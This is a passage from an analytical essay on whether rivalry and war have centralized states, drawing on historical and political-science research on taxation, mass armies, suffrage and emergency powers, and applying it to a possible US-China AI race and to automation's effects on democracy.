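Neither ruler centralizes when money matters little in war. When it matters a lot, the cohesive state pulls ahead of the divided one, which is roughly what happened with England and Poland. The divided state would centralize only if the stake rose above 150.

The simple rule omits that a threat can make rulers centralize less than they would in peace. In peace, a ruler who increases yearly revenue by one unit gains two units, one in each of the model's two periods. If war with an evenly matched country is certain, the ruler spends the first unit on fighting and has an even chance of keeping the second, so the increase is directly worth only half a unit. A better chance of victory has to make up the other one and a half units. In the simplest version of the model, it does so only if λ is more than three-quarters of c, which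 measures how steeply the cost of centralizing rises. (The full model measures λ and c on different scales from the example above.) Below that point, the ruler centralizes less than in peace, partly because the enemy may capture the tax system.

Gennaioli and Voth examined 153 major battles between 1500 and 1780 to see whether the side with more revenue tended to win. Before 1600 it won only 8 of 19 battles. It won about 64 percent of the time in the seventeenth century and about 60 percent in the eighteenth. They also found that countries with more ethnically mixed populations raised less revenue per person, and that this gap widened after 1650, when money had begun to matter more in battle. Their main example of a divided state is Spain, where Catalonia, Portugal and Naples rebelled when the chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, tried to spread the tax burden beyond Castile.

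They present these results only as correlations, and nineteen battles is a very small sample. A uniform population may also be partly a result of state building, since a strong state can make its people more alike, for instance through schools and a common official language. The model is more useful than the statistics because readers can use it to work out what they would need to know about a new kind of rivalry before predicting its effects.

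### What the rule would mean for AI

For AI, λ is how much success in the race depends on resources a government can gather. It is high if the country with the most chips and electricity reliably gets the best models, and low if new methods reach rivals within months. Δr is harder to judge, because merging the leading American companies would improve the country's position against China only to the extent that it ended duplicate work.

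C measures the resistance a government must overcome from companies, regional governments, legislators, judges and voters. The United States has many institutions that can block a plan, so it resembles the divided state more than China does. It had the same institutions during the Cold War and kept competing, buying much of what it needed from private firms, as Friedberg showed. Rulers in the model don't have this option, because they get nothing from districts they don't control. Applied mechanically, the model implies that China would centralize and the United States would drop out of the race. A high C may instead lead a government to compete through contracts, without making it less competitive.

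If leaders think superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, the stake V might be 1,000 instead of 100. The gain from centralizing would then be 20 even with λ at 0.2, and the divided state would centralize too. Such leaders could override much opposition for a small improvement in their chances. AI may also reduce C by letting a small central staff do monitoring and paperwork that used to require local officials' cooperation.

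### Rivalry without war

The United States and China have not gone to war over AI, so the closest historical parallels are countries that felt threatened for a long time without much fighting. Thies (2005), in *War, Rivalry, and State Building in Latin America*, argued that researchers were wrong to focus on counting wars. He instead measured Latin American states' rivalries over time, including rivalries with groups inside their own borders.

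*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar, 2016) summarizes Thies's findings on twentieth-century South America. Long and threatening rivalries increased governments' ability to raise taxes, while wars between states had no significant effect on it and civil wars reduced it. Thies found similar results for Central America and for sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 2000. These findings support Hintze's view that constant tension matters more than individual battles, and they are probably the best statistical evidence that competition short of war can strengthen a state.

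Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar's own results are less favorable to the idea that outside threats centralize states. They studied taxation since 1815 and found that rivalry by itself had no significant effect until 1945. After 1945 the effect depended on a country's political system and allies. Under military pressure, democracies with strong allies lowered taxes at first, moved spending toward social programs, and eventually collected more tax. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes quickly but built no lasting tax institutions. Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar suggest this is because an ally's protection lets a government spend less on its own defense. A democracy that relies on American AI for its security might similarly have little reason to centralize control of its own AI. This applies less to the United States, since it is the ally others rely on.

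Higher taxes show that a state has become stronger, but not who controls it. *Outside-In* (Gibler 2010) proposes that outside threats shift authority from the legislature and courts to the executive in two steps. First, a serious threat gives opposition groups a strong reason to support the leader, even in countries that aren't democracies. The leader then uses this support to reduce the number of veto players, the institutions or parties whose agreement a policy change requires. For example, a president might get a friendly legislature to limit the courts' powers during a border crisis.

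In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler extend the argument to threats that remain in the background. They argue that such threats concentrate authority in the executive and make it easier to keep a large army, and that these effects together weaken democratic institutions. Hintze described a similar combination in Prussia. Territorial threats don't always undermine democracy, since India has been a democracy for most of its history despite long territorial disputes with Pakistan and China.

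All of this research on the executive concerns threats to a country's own territory. Gibler thinks territorial disputes differ fundamentally from other international conflicts, and people might plausibly rally around a leader when they fear invasion but not when a foreign company releases a better model. His theory therefore gives a reason to expect a weaker effect from an AI race. The effect could be stronger if citizens came to see AI as a way to attack their homes, for instance by shutting down power grids. For China, the rivalry is also partly territorial because Beijing claims Taiwan, but China's leaders have few veto players left to remove.

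A threat may also change how a government treats its citizens. In more than 5,000 observations, each covering one country in one year, greater external threat was associated with both higher state capacity and more repression. More capable states repressed somewhat less, other things being equal, but this offset less than a tenth of the additional repression associated with the threat. Higher state capacity would therefore do little to protect people whose government felt threatened.

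### Threats that failed to build states

China's history is a difficult case for the bellicist thesis that war builds strong states. Early modern China fought wars with other states in 56 percent of years, slightly more often than England or France. Yet in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries its government collected no more than 1 percent of the economy in taxes. In *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, the political scientist Yuhua Wang attributes this partly to the kind of fighting. Between 1000 and 1799, more than 65 percent of conflicts in China were rebellions and civil wars, whereas most in Europe were between rival states.

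Officials also blocked reform when the danger from outside was severe. In 1069 the Song emperor Shenzong and his minister Wang Anshi began to build a national standing army and a central tax system, much as European rulers did later. Powerful politicians fought the reforms and got them abolished in 1085. Yuhua Wang used tomb inscriptions to reconstruct the family networks of 137 leading politicians. He argues that those whose relatives lived close together could protect their families more cheaply through local kinship groups than by paying taxes to the state, so they had little interest in strengthening it. In 1127 Jurchen invaders from the north defeated the dynasty and drove it south.

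The state's survival was at stake, but resistance was still too hard to overcome. The politicians who opposed the reforms had their own means of protection. A large AI company with good security might likewise think it could guard its models better alone than under government control, and might resist even if it agreed that the foreign threat was real.

Hui, in *How Tilly’s State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, defends Tilly by arguing that war brought bureaucracy and even citizenship to China in the centuries before the Qin unified the country in 221 BCE, long before they appeared in Europe. Gennaioli and Voth disagree, and give the same period as an example of frequent war without highly capable central government. Hui also thinks that most objections to Tilly only specify the conditions his argument needs, such as rulers who have no other source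 of money and land scarce enough to be worth fighting over. This is reasonable, since Tilly never proposed a universal law. But each new condition makes the argument harder to refute and less useful for predicting the effects of AI rivalry.

Latin America is the other region where scholars have most often rejected the thesis. The sociologist Miguel Angel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (1997) that war did not make states there because it came before governments had established their authority and found allies in society. Many governments could also pay for wars with foreign loans and customs duties, so they had less need for an efficient tax system.

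In *Bringing War Back in* (2021), Schenoni replies that the effect of war depends on who wins. Latin America is a good place to test this because the losers survived as states. Using records from 1865 to 1913, Schenoni compared how countries changed after losing a war with how the others changed. After accounting for factors such as exports and army size, he found that losers had 391 fewer miles of railway (the average country had about 2,000 miles in 1900) and collected about 17 percent less revenue per person (Schenoni gives 20 percent). A stricter test, which starts from each country's revenue in the previous year, gives a drop of only 2 percent, but this is the effect in a single year and would accumulate.

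Paraguay is the most dramatic example. Before it went to war with Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay in the 1860s, its state owned 90 percent of the land, ran an iron foundry and a shipyard, and had a larger army than its three enemies combined. After its defeat, the people who had built this state lost power, and their successors sold off the public land. In Argentina, which had been badly divided, victory strengthened the politicians who wanted a central government.

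Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In*, a later book with the same main title, argues that what a state builds during a war is provisional until the war ends, because victory makes the people who built it popular and defeat discredits them. In this account, Germany and Japan recovered after 1945 because the Cold War gave them a new threat and a powerful supporter. An AI race may never end so clearly, in which case neither victory nor defeat would settle whether new government powers should stay. A setback could also have the opposite effect from the one Schenoni describes, as the launch of the first Soviet satellite did in the United States.

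### When a threat divides a country

An outside threat can also split a country. According to *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity*, 62 percent of the countries that had a serious dispute with another state between 1946 and 2000 also had a civil war in that period. More than two-thirds of the civil wars occurred within two years of such a dispute, but only about 12 percent occurred that close to a full-scale war between states. Civil war may also cause the outside conflict by attracting foreign intervention.

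Outside threats led Mexico to centralize power in 1829 but not in the 1840s. When Spain tried to reconquer the country in 1829, rival factions stopped fighting for a time, Congress gave President Vicente Guerrero extraordinary powers, and he introduced the first national income tax since independence, which the government abandoned two years later. When the United States threatened Mexico in the 1840s, General Paredes marched his reserve army toward the capital to take power instead of going to the border. In early 1847, units of the National Guard fought each other in Mexico City. The government raised money by mortgaging and selling church property, and did not attempt a similar tax reform.

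The difference was due to the domestic opposition, which preferred the government to the Spanish in 1829. In the 1840s, many Mexicans instead saw an opportunity in the government's weakness. During the Cold War, governments and rebels in many countries could each hope for help from a superpower, which gave both a reason to keep fighting. *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war* (Gibler and Miller, 2014) gives a more optimistic account, in which people who feel their territory is in danger usually pay willingly for a larger army.

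A milder form of the same problem could affect AI policy, even though neither the United States nor China is close to civil war. If one party used the AI race to help its supporters or punish its opponents, the other party might see the government as a greater danger than the foreign rival and block measures it would otherwise accept. Gibler's theory would then fail at its first step, because the opposition would not rally behind the government.

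### The cost of governing from the center

Other research suggests that transport and communications do more to centralize states than competition does. The argument is that rulers want as much revenue as they can get, whether or not an enemy threatens them. Better roads and faster messages make it cheaper to send officials to a distant province, which a threat does not, and a richer province gives those officials more to collect.

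Two empires that came under growing pressure around 1800 illustrate the argument. In the Oyo Empire, in what is now Nigeria, goods moved slowly and the king lived mostly on tribute. The large town of Saki, for example, sent two rams and ten bags of cowrie shells a year and otherwise governed itself. Oyo never developed central tax collection and eventually collapsed. In southern India, where trade and transport were better, the ruler of Mysore, Tipu Sultan, replaced private tax collectors with officials who answered to the capital.

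In this account, competition still speeds up centralization where the center could already govern easily, because it weakens the bargaining position of provinces that need protection. The evidence is a mathematical model and two cases chosen to illustrate it, so it doesn't establish that communications matter more than competition in general. But it suggests that AI could centralize government even without a foreign rival, if it made direct administration much easier. Ending the race with China would then remove only part of the pressure to centralize.

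### Cause and effect

Strong states may fight more wars because they are strong, so a correlation between war and state strength doesn't show which came first. In the European border data, large states that had already gained land through war were more likely to start new wars. The researchers found that peace treaties transferred most of the land that changed hands in war, so those gains at least came after the fighting. They accept that the overall relationship runs in both directions and that they can't fully separate the two effects.

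Gennaioli and Voth include the decision to go to war in a later version of their model. When money decides wars, the richer ruler attacks, expecting to win. When money matters little, the poorer ruler attacks, hoping to capture a wealthier neighbor's revenue. In both cases, the record of who fought whom reflects how strong the states already were.

Schenoni best answers the problem. Historians regard many of the decisive battles in his wars as close to accidental, and the countries that later lost had been developing much like the others. The later differences are therefore probably due to winning or losing. But this doesn't show what preparing for war did, because winners and losers both prepared. Preparation is the part of the process that most resembles an AI race.

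With AI, cause and effect will be even harder to separate. Officials who want more control over companies have a reason to emphasize the Chinese threat, as Tilly's comparison with protection rackets implies, so a plan to centralize could come before the sense of danger. More capable AI could also cause both the sense of danger and the centralization. If a model can hack banks and hospitals, a government will want some control over it even if no other country has a similar one. The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024 although it was not a serious contender to build superintelligence first, so some government control would probably have come without the race. One way to tell the causes apart is to check whether new controls follow a rival's advance or an accident at home.

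### Competition and the spread of new technology

Competition between states may also affect how quickly they adopt AI. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad found that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when international power was less concentrated in a few states, and that changes in the distribution of power came before changes in adoption. They argue that this is because leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to promote new technology. China's rise has made power less concentrated than it was in the 1990s, so this evidence suggests that governments will push AI harder than they would if the United States dominated alone.

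A government can speed up adoption without centralizing power by training engineers, subsidizing companies or removing regulations, all of which leave development in private hands. Faster adoption therefore fits the fourth view at least as well as the first. But railways and telegraphs also helped governments reach distant provinces. If the cost of governing from the center matters as much as the cases of Oyo and Mysore suggest, rivalry could centralize states indirectly by speeding the adoption of such technologies. A ministry that adopts AI to keep up with China can then use it to supervise towns and companies that it previously left alone.

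## Whether rulers who need soldiers and taxpayers must share power

Rulers who went to war came to depend on the people who fought and funded it. Tilly thought that subjects who resisted could win courts and assemblies in exchange for cooperating. Rivalry may therefore have both strengthened central government and widened political rights. Several writers fear that AI will preserve the first effect and remove the second, because a government with capable machines would need fewer soldiers and eventually fewer workers.

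### Why war spared some assemblies

In *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), Brian Downing asked why representative assemblies survived the wars of early modern Europe in some countries but not others. In his account, much of Europe entered the sixteenth century with assemblies that voted on taxes, towns that governed themselves, and some respect for law, even among kings. As war became more expensive, rulers who had to get most of their men and money from their own subjects clashed with the assemblies and usually destroyed or bypassed them, as in Brandenburg-Prussia and France.

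Assemblies were more likely to survive where the state could find resources elsewhere. The Dutch Republic had trade, cheap credit, allies, and rivers that slowed invaders, and Sweden had its German conquests. England avoided the heaviest land wars until Parliament was secure. Poland kept its assembly but never built a modern army, and lost its independence. The Dutch and the Swedes also recruited many of their soldiers abroad. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) note in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that about half of the Dutch army was foreign, and so were more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War.

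Downing studied only a handful of cases, and Britain does not fit his theory well. In the eighteenth century, Britain taxed its people more heavily than France did, yet Parliament grew stronger. Expensive wars seem to have made the crown more dependent on an assembly once that assembly firmly controlled taxation.

Downing's theory is fairly encouraging about AI. Private money pays for most American frontier models, so the US government can compete without overriding Congress, much as the Dutch could fight without crushing their assemblies. But when a government asks little of its citizens, they also have little they can withhold to influence it.

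### Votes in exchange for service

The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) that rulers shared power when they needed more from ordinary people. Ancient Athens depended on its fleet, and each warship needed about 170 rowers, many of them too poor to buy a soldier's armor. Poor male citizens gained a real voice in government, although citizens were only about 10 to 20 percent of the residents. Early modern monarchs could hire soldiers instead, so they bargained mainly with people who had money. On this account, modern democracy came when wars required huge numbers of men and huge sums of money. Ordinary people got votes, and the rich, who paid, got legal protection for their property.

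The two theories are compatible if power-sharing depends on whether a ruler can simply take what he needs. A king with a hired army could force a town to pay. A government that wanted a tenth of its population in uniform would have found it much harder to force them all to serve.

In 1918, with millions of men under arms, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on automation and democracy, notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. One explanation is that a government can easily break a promise to reward soldiers after the fighting, but soldiers with the vote can punish it for doing so.

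The timing of suffrage reforms is weaker evidence than it looks that the need for soldiers brought them about. The Netherlands and Sweden stayed neutral in the First World War but adopted universal suffrage at about the same time as countries that fought, and fear of revolution was a major cause of Sweden's reform. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. Military service also didn't always bring political rights. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Stalin drafted roughly 30 million people and never held a free election.

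Rulers who needed soldiers had a reason to offer them something, but land, patriotism or fear could take the place of political rights. Onorato and colleagues point out that the Chinese Communists recruited their army in the 1940s while abolishing landlords' privileges, and that people who fight may demand equal treatment without getting democracy.

### Taxes on the rich

The evidence is better for taxation, where researchers can compare rates across countries. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argued in *The Conscription of Wealth* that most scholars had given electoral democracy and workers' parties too much credit for redistribution and mass warfare too little. Before 1914, no country taxed its highest earners' income at more than 10 percent, Scheve told Stanford News (2016). Top rates in countries that raised mass armies for the First World War went above 70 percent during or just after the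 war, and some passed 90 percent in the Second World War. The New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* reports that top rates in the mobilized economies rose overall from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent, and that limited wars had no such effect.

Juliana Londoño Vélez found a similar pattern in rich countries, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). Wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served raised top tax rates substantially, and she credits war, not democracy, with the rise of progressive income tax. Scheve gives democracy a larger role. He says that the countries most in need of money did not tax the rich the most, and that democracies with strong norms of equal treatment tended to respond to mobilization with higher rates.

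This matters for AI because Scheve and Stasavage's explanation is about fairness more than bargaining power. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, they argue that people accept special taxes on the rich most readily when the state has already favored the rich in some other way. A military draft favored them by taking poor men's lives while rich men kept their property and sometimes profited from the war. Slides for *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015) quote David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, as saying in 1914 that men who could not volunteer would not "grudge a fair share of their possessions".

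EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of their book, gives the most praise to the comparison between countries that mobilized and countries that did not. No government joined the First World War because it was good at collecting taxes, so the war probably caused the difference. Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, another review, accepts the link with mobilization but questions the explanation. Other researchers find that the effect of war varied by country. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited*, which covers 20 developed economies, finds that rates rose much less where fighting had destroyed factories and buildings, because governments wanted owners to rebuild. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, conclude that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent the increase.

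If Dorr and Shin are right, AI would make such taxes harder to pass by making its owners richer. The fairness theory offers slightly more hope. If a government favored AI companies with public land, cheap electricity and exemptions from regulation, voters could demand compensation even if nobody had been drafted.

### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

For most of history, governments could not have made this bargain because they had no way to use millions of soldiers. Wagons could not carry enough food for a very large army, so it had to take food from the surrounding country. Napoleon moved quickly in part to keep his men from starving. Railways removed this limit, and the telegraph let commanders direct forces spread over a wide area.

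Onorato and colleagues tested the idea with data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The averages below cover only years when a power was at war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| Eighteenth | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Nineteenth | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Twentieth | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

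Nineteen of the twenty highest shares of population mobilized are from the twentieth century. The other is Sweden's in 1632, the seventeenth-century maximum, which foreign troops inflated. In the average war before 1900, a great power mobilized less than 2 percent of its population, the threshold Londoño Vélez used to define a mass war.

To date the change, the researchers compared each country's army before and after three dates. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war, armies were about 2 million men larger and included an extra 2.1 percent of the population. After 1970, around when modern cruise missiles appeared, the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859. The French Revolution of 1789, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made no measurable difference across the thirteen powers.

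Conscription also fits the technological explanation. Several states drafted poor men long before the railway, but except in Prussia, and briefly in revolutionary France, governments did not try to make military service universal until the late nineteenth century or later. Austria tried in 1868, Russia in 1874, Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917. Even Prussia's system, which dated from 1813, gave the upper classes many ways to avoid service.

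A more direct test found that countries with more railway track mobilized more people and countries with cruise missiles mobilized fewer. Earlier research suggests that governments expecting war, with few exceptions, took over existing railways instead of building more, so a desire for big armies probably doesn't explain the railway finding. The missile finding is less certain, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and no comparable evidence rules out that countries bought missiles because they wanted smaller armies.

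In Stanford FSI's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve doubts that top tax rates will return to their postwar levels, because he expects drones and professional soldiers to fight future wars.

### The argument that AI ends the bargain

One argument for pessimism about democracy is that it has been rare. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all that time most of them were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years. Some ancient Greek cities also came close to democracy for about two hundred years before losing it.

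Industrialization is one popular explanation for the modern exception. Landowners had good reason to fear poor voters, who might divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to lose by sharing power, since factories are harder to divide and easier to move, and the owners benefited from the schools that voters wanted. Industry also crowded workers into cities, where they could strike or riot together, which made it more dangerous for elites to refuse to share power.

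Full automation would reverse both effects. Strikes wouldn't hurt owners, machines could break up protests, and a ruler wouldn't need conscripts. People without wages might also demand far more redistribution, which would give the owners of AI a stronger reason to resist democracy. A 2021 forecast based on this argument put the chance at about four in five that a much smaller share of people would live under democracy a thousand years from now. That estimate can't be very reliable, since the argument rests on one two-century trend and a contested theory about its cause. Some changes, including the spread of states themselves, have lasted for thousands of years.

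*Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes and others in International Studies Quarterly (2024), adds competition between states to this argument. A country cannot choose freely among the forms of government that technology allows, because it has to keep up with other countries. New technology can therefore leave people worse off even though it makes a better society possible.

Suppose two forms of government are available, and a state survives only if it is at least 90 percent as strong as a state with the stronger form. A new technology then makes both forms stronger and more comfortable to live under.

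| Form of government | Strength before | Welfare before | Strength after | Welfare after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 100 | 8 | 120 | 10 |
| Autocracy | 80 | 3 | 150 | 4 |

Before the new technology, only democracy survives. Afterwards, democracy is 80 percent as strong as autocracy and disappears. Welfare therefore falls from 8 to 4, although it would have risen to 10 under a democracy with the new technology.

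The result depends on how harsh the competition is. If a state needed only 75 percent of the leader's strength to survive, democracy would last in both periods. Nuclear weapons probably make competition less harsh, because a country that falls behind economically can still deter an invasion. A decisive advantage from AI would make competition much harsher. The prediction also requires autocracy to gain more from AI than democracy does, which nobody has yet established.

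Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine recount the model's ancient examples in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have the best weapons, and power became centralized. Iron later equipped large armies of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell. But weapons alone don't determine politics. Foot soldiers had largely ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, yet the next two centuries brought absolute monarchy to much of Europe.

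"The Intelligence Curse", by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government. Drago and Laine argue that today's powerful states and companies treat people fairly well because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did this work, governments would have less reason to invest in their citizens, just as some oil states have little reason to educate theirs. Drago and Laine admit that cultures and institutions can resist such incentives for a long time. They don't think abundance would solve the problem, because greed and competition between states continue at any level of wealth. They want people to build technologies that keep ordinary workers useful and spread control of AI.

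Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing research on how democracies arise and last. He considers large-scale automation of work and rising inequality the greatest threats to democracy, with automation of the armed forces contributing. He adds that AI could remove one of autocracy's old weaknesses by helping a central office handle the volume of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Because his review deliberately concentrates on transitions that rulers started or assisted, and leaves out most revolutions, it probably overstates how much democracy depends on whether elites find it useful.

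Rivalry makes all these problems worse, because it gives governments a reason to automate before they know how automation will affect politics. A president might want to keep human soldiers partly because they can refuse illegal orders. But if China's automated forces were faster and cheaper, generals would press hard to copy them.

### What happened after the mass army

The end of the mass army is a partial test of whether voters kept their rights only because governments needed them as soldiers. If so, those rights should have weakened once governments stopped drafting them. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States had lowered the voting age to 18, partly because it seemed wrong to send people to war who could not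 vote. The voting age is still 18, even though the draft has ended.

Democracy also spread as mass armies declined. Greece, Portugal and Spain became democracies in the 1970s, followed by much of Latin America and eastern Europe. This is strong evidence against the claim that democracy can't last without mass military service.

The economic side of the bargain has lasted less well than the vote. EuropeNow notes that taxes on the rich have been falling since the 1970s. Scheve and Stasavage's theory would predict this, though the growing ease of moving money abroad may also explain it. The vote may have lasted better because people can use it to defend it. A politician can propose cutting a tax on millionaires without losing many votes, but anyone who proposes to disenfranchise half the electorate must first win an election in which that half can vote, or bypass the election.

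Retired people are probably the best evidence that legal power can work without economic leverage. They can't strike and armies don't recruit them, yet in most rich democracies they receive large pensions and public health care, and politicians are usually afraid to cut either. But they are a minority with working children and grandchildren, and younger voters expect to grow old too, so their example doesn't show how a society would treat its people if hardly anyone had leverage.

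Taxation gives a different reason for optimism, since a government that no longer needs conscripts still needs money. Assemblies bargained with kings over taxes centuries before mass armies existed. According to Onorato and colleagues, rulers accepted this because people paid more willingly when they had consented, and lenders trusted a state whose assembly watched its spending. Von Knebel thinks taxpayers might still restrain a government from going to war after it had automated its army.

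However, those early assemblies represented the people who paid, who were often few. Only a small minority of British men could vote before 1832, although Parliament had controlled taxation for more than a century. A government's need for revenue protects most people only if most people supply it. In the United States today, most people do so through individual income and payroll taxes, which bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

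### If AI replaced most paid work

The end of mass armies would then be of little use as a precedent. Democracy survived when governments stopped needing conscripts, but they still needed the same people to build weapons, run hospitals and pay taxes. Automating most work would remove several of these needs at once, and no democracy has been through that.

The argument from taxation would also no longer apply to most people. Taxes on wages would raise little revenue, so the government would depend on the companies and investors that owned the AI. It might have to share power with them, as the crown once did with landowners and merchants. If the state owned the AI, it might not have to share power with anyone. Consumption taxes would give most people little leverage, because people without wages would pay them with money the government had given them.

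Oil states show that this problem is serious but has exceptions. The Gulf monarchies use oil money to pay for generous services and hold few meaningful elections. Von Knebel thinks automated autocracies of this kind might be especially stable, since people might support a government that kept them comfortable. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it stayed one. The order seems to matter, so countries that have strong institutions before automation might keep them. But Norway still needed its people's work and taxes, which makes it a weaker precedent.

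Legal power is the only answer that would not automatically fail, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. A majority could vote to tax AI companies, take a share of their profits, or forbid the automation of the police. Its best chance would come while the government still needed people's work, because they could then respond to any attempt to ignore the law by striking as well as voting. After that, they would have to rely on officials, soldiers and machines that refused to enforce illegal orders.

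Armed resistance would probably be a poor substitute for the bargaining power citizens have as soldiers and taxpayers. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Cheap autonomous weapons could strengthen citizens, but they would strengthen terrorists too. Still, occupying armies have found it very hard to control hostile populations, even with far better weapons. But a government that only wanted to protect its mines, power stations and data centers could leave the rest of the country largely alone, though these sites depend on long power lines and roads that a hostile population could attack.

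Automation is also unlikely to replace everyone at once. If AI did nine-tenths of paid work, the electricians, technicians and miners who did the rest could shut down the economy more easily than most workers can now. They might use that power to protect everyone's rights, or they might settle for privileges of their own, as the male citizens of Athens did while women, foreigners and slaves had no vote.

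## Whether emergency powers are given back

Governments in a crisis often take powers that they promise to return. If they usually do, an AI race might centralize power only until the race ends. The main reason to expect centralization to outlast the race is the ratchet effect, in which governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis.

### Higgs, Peacock and Wiseman

The best-known version of the idea is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of American government by the economic historian Robert Higgs. According to a summary on Econlib, an economics website, Higgs argues that the federal government grew mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression, and that it lost much of its new power after each crisis but never all of it.

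Higgs explains how governments gain emergency powers and then keep them. In a crisis people want the government to act, and officials prefer orders to taxes because orders hide the cost. With a draft, for instance, the government gets soldiers without paying the wages that would attract volunteers. The new agencies gain staff and clients who want to keep them, and courts approve measures that later governments cite as precedents. People also get used to a larger government and stop objecting, which Higgs considers especially important. He doesn't think a crisis is enough by itself to expand government. In the depression of the 1890s, the federal government refused most demands for intervention because its leaders still believed in limited government.

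By the usual measures, the American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, which publishes Higgs's book. Higgs thinks these measures leave out much of the growth, because a government can gain authority over private decisions without spending much. An AI licensing rule, for example, might give the government such authority and cost the Treasury almost nothing.

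*The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) describes a similar pattern in Britain. Government spending rose from 9 percent of national product in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955, jumping around the wars and then staying near the new level. Peacock and Wiseman argued that in quiet times voters' ideas about tolerable taxes hold spending down, even when they want more services. A war, they said, makes people accept higher taxes, and afterwards the government can spend the money on other things, since it is "harder to get the saddle on the horse than to keep it there". They called this the displacement effect.

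To check whether the jumps were more than the cost of war itself, Peacock and Wiseman removed debt interest, war pensions and all defense spending from the figures, and the jumps remained. Part of the reason was what they called an inspection effect, in which war reveals problems that governments had ignored, such as poor health care and housing. They also found that local authorities' share of public spending shrank, especially after the Second World War, so authority moved from local to national government as well. But they did not claim that every crisis has lasting effects.

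Tyler Cowen objects that most of this growth would probably have happened without war. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he notes that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914. This is a good objection to the claim that war explains the size of modern government, but a weaker one to Peacock and Wiseman, who accepted that other causes mattered and mainly wanted to explain why spending grew in jumps.

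### How much American spending fell back

The official budget figures below are for fiscal years, which then ran from July to June. The shares of the economy for the First World War are approximate.

| | Before | Peak | After | Part of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, federal spending | $0.7 billion (1916) | $18.5 billion (1919) | $2.9 billion (1927) | 12% |
| First World War, share of the economy | 1.5% | 23% | 3% | 7% |
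| Second World War, federal spending | $9.5 billion (1940) | $92.7 billion (1945) | $29.8 billion (1948) | 24% |
| Second World War, share of the economy | 9.6% | 41% | 11.3% | 5% |

The dollar figures overstate how much of the wartime increase remained, because prices rose by about 60 percent between 1916 and 1927 and about 70 percent between 1940 and 1948. As a share of the economy, spending lost more than nine-tenths of its wartime increase both times. Still, government spending was about twice as large a share of the economy in 1927 as in 1916. Much of the difference came from paying for the war. Interest on the national debt alone was about $790 million in 1927, more than total government spending in 1916.

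By 1948 spending had fallen almost to its prewar share, although the prewar figure already included the New Deal. It then rose to about 20 percent of the economy by 1953 because of the Korean War and the arms race with the Soviet Union. The large American government of the 1950s owed more to this new rivalry than to a failure to cut spending after World War II. A new rivalry is a somewhat different danger from the ratchet, and it resembles an AI race more closely.

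### Four powers and what became of them

Legal authority can last long after the spending ends, so spending figures are little guide to whether it has been given back. Four American cases show how much the outcome can vary.

| Power | What the government took | Why | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad control, 1917–1920 | The running of most of the country's railroads | Freight was piling up on the way to Atlantic ports | The owners got their lines back, with more regulation |
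| Price and production controls in the Second World War | Power to cap prices and rents, ration goods and stop civilian production | To free materials for weapons and limit inflation | Most controls ended by late 1946 |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | A monopoly on nuclear materials, and secrecy over research | To keep other countries from getting the bomb | Companies could own reactors from 1954, but weapons secrecy remains |
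| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Power to put defense orders first, expand production and control prices | To arm for the Korean War without shortages or inflation | Price controls lapsed in 1953, but the core of the act remains |

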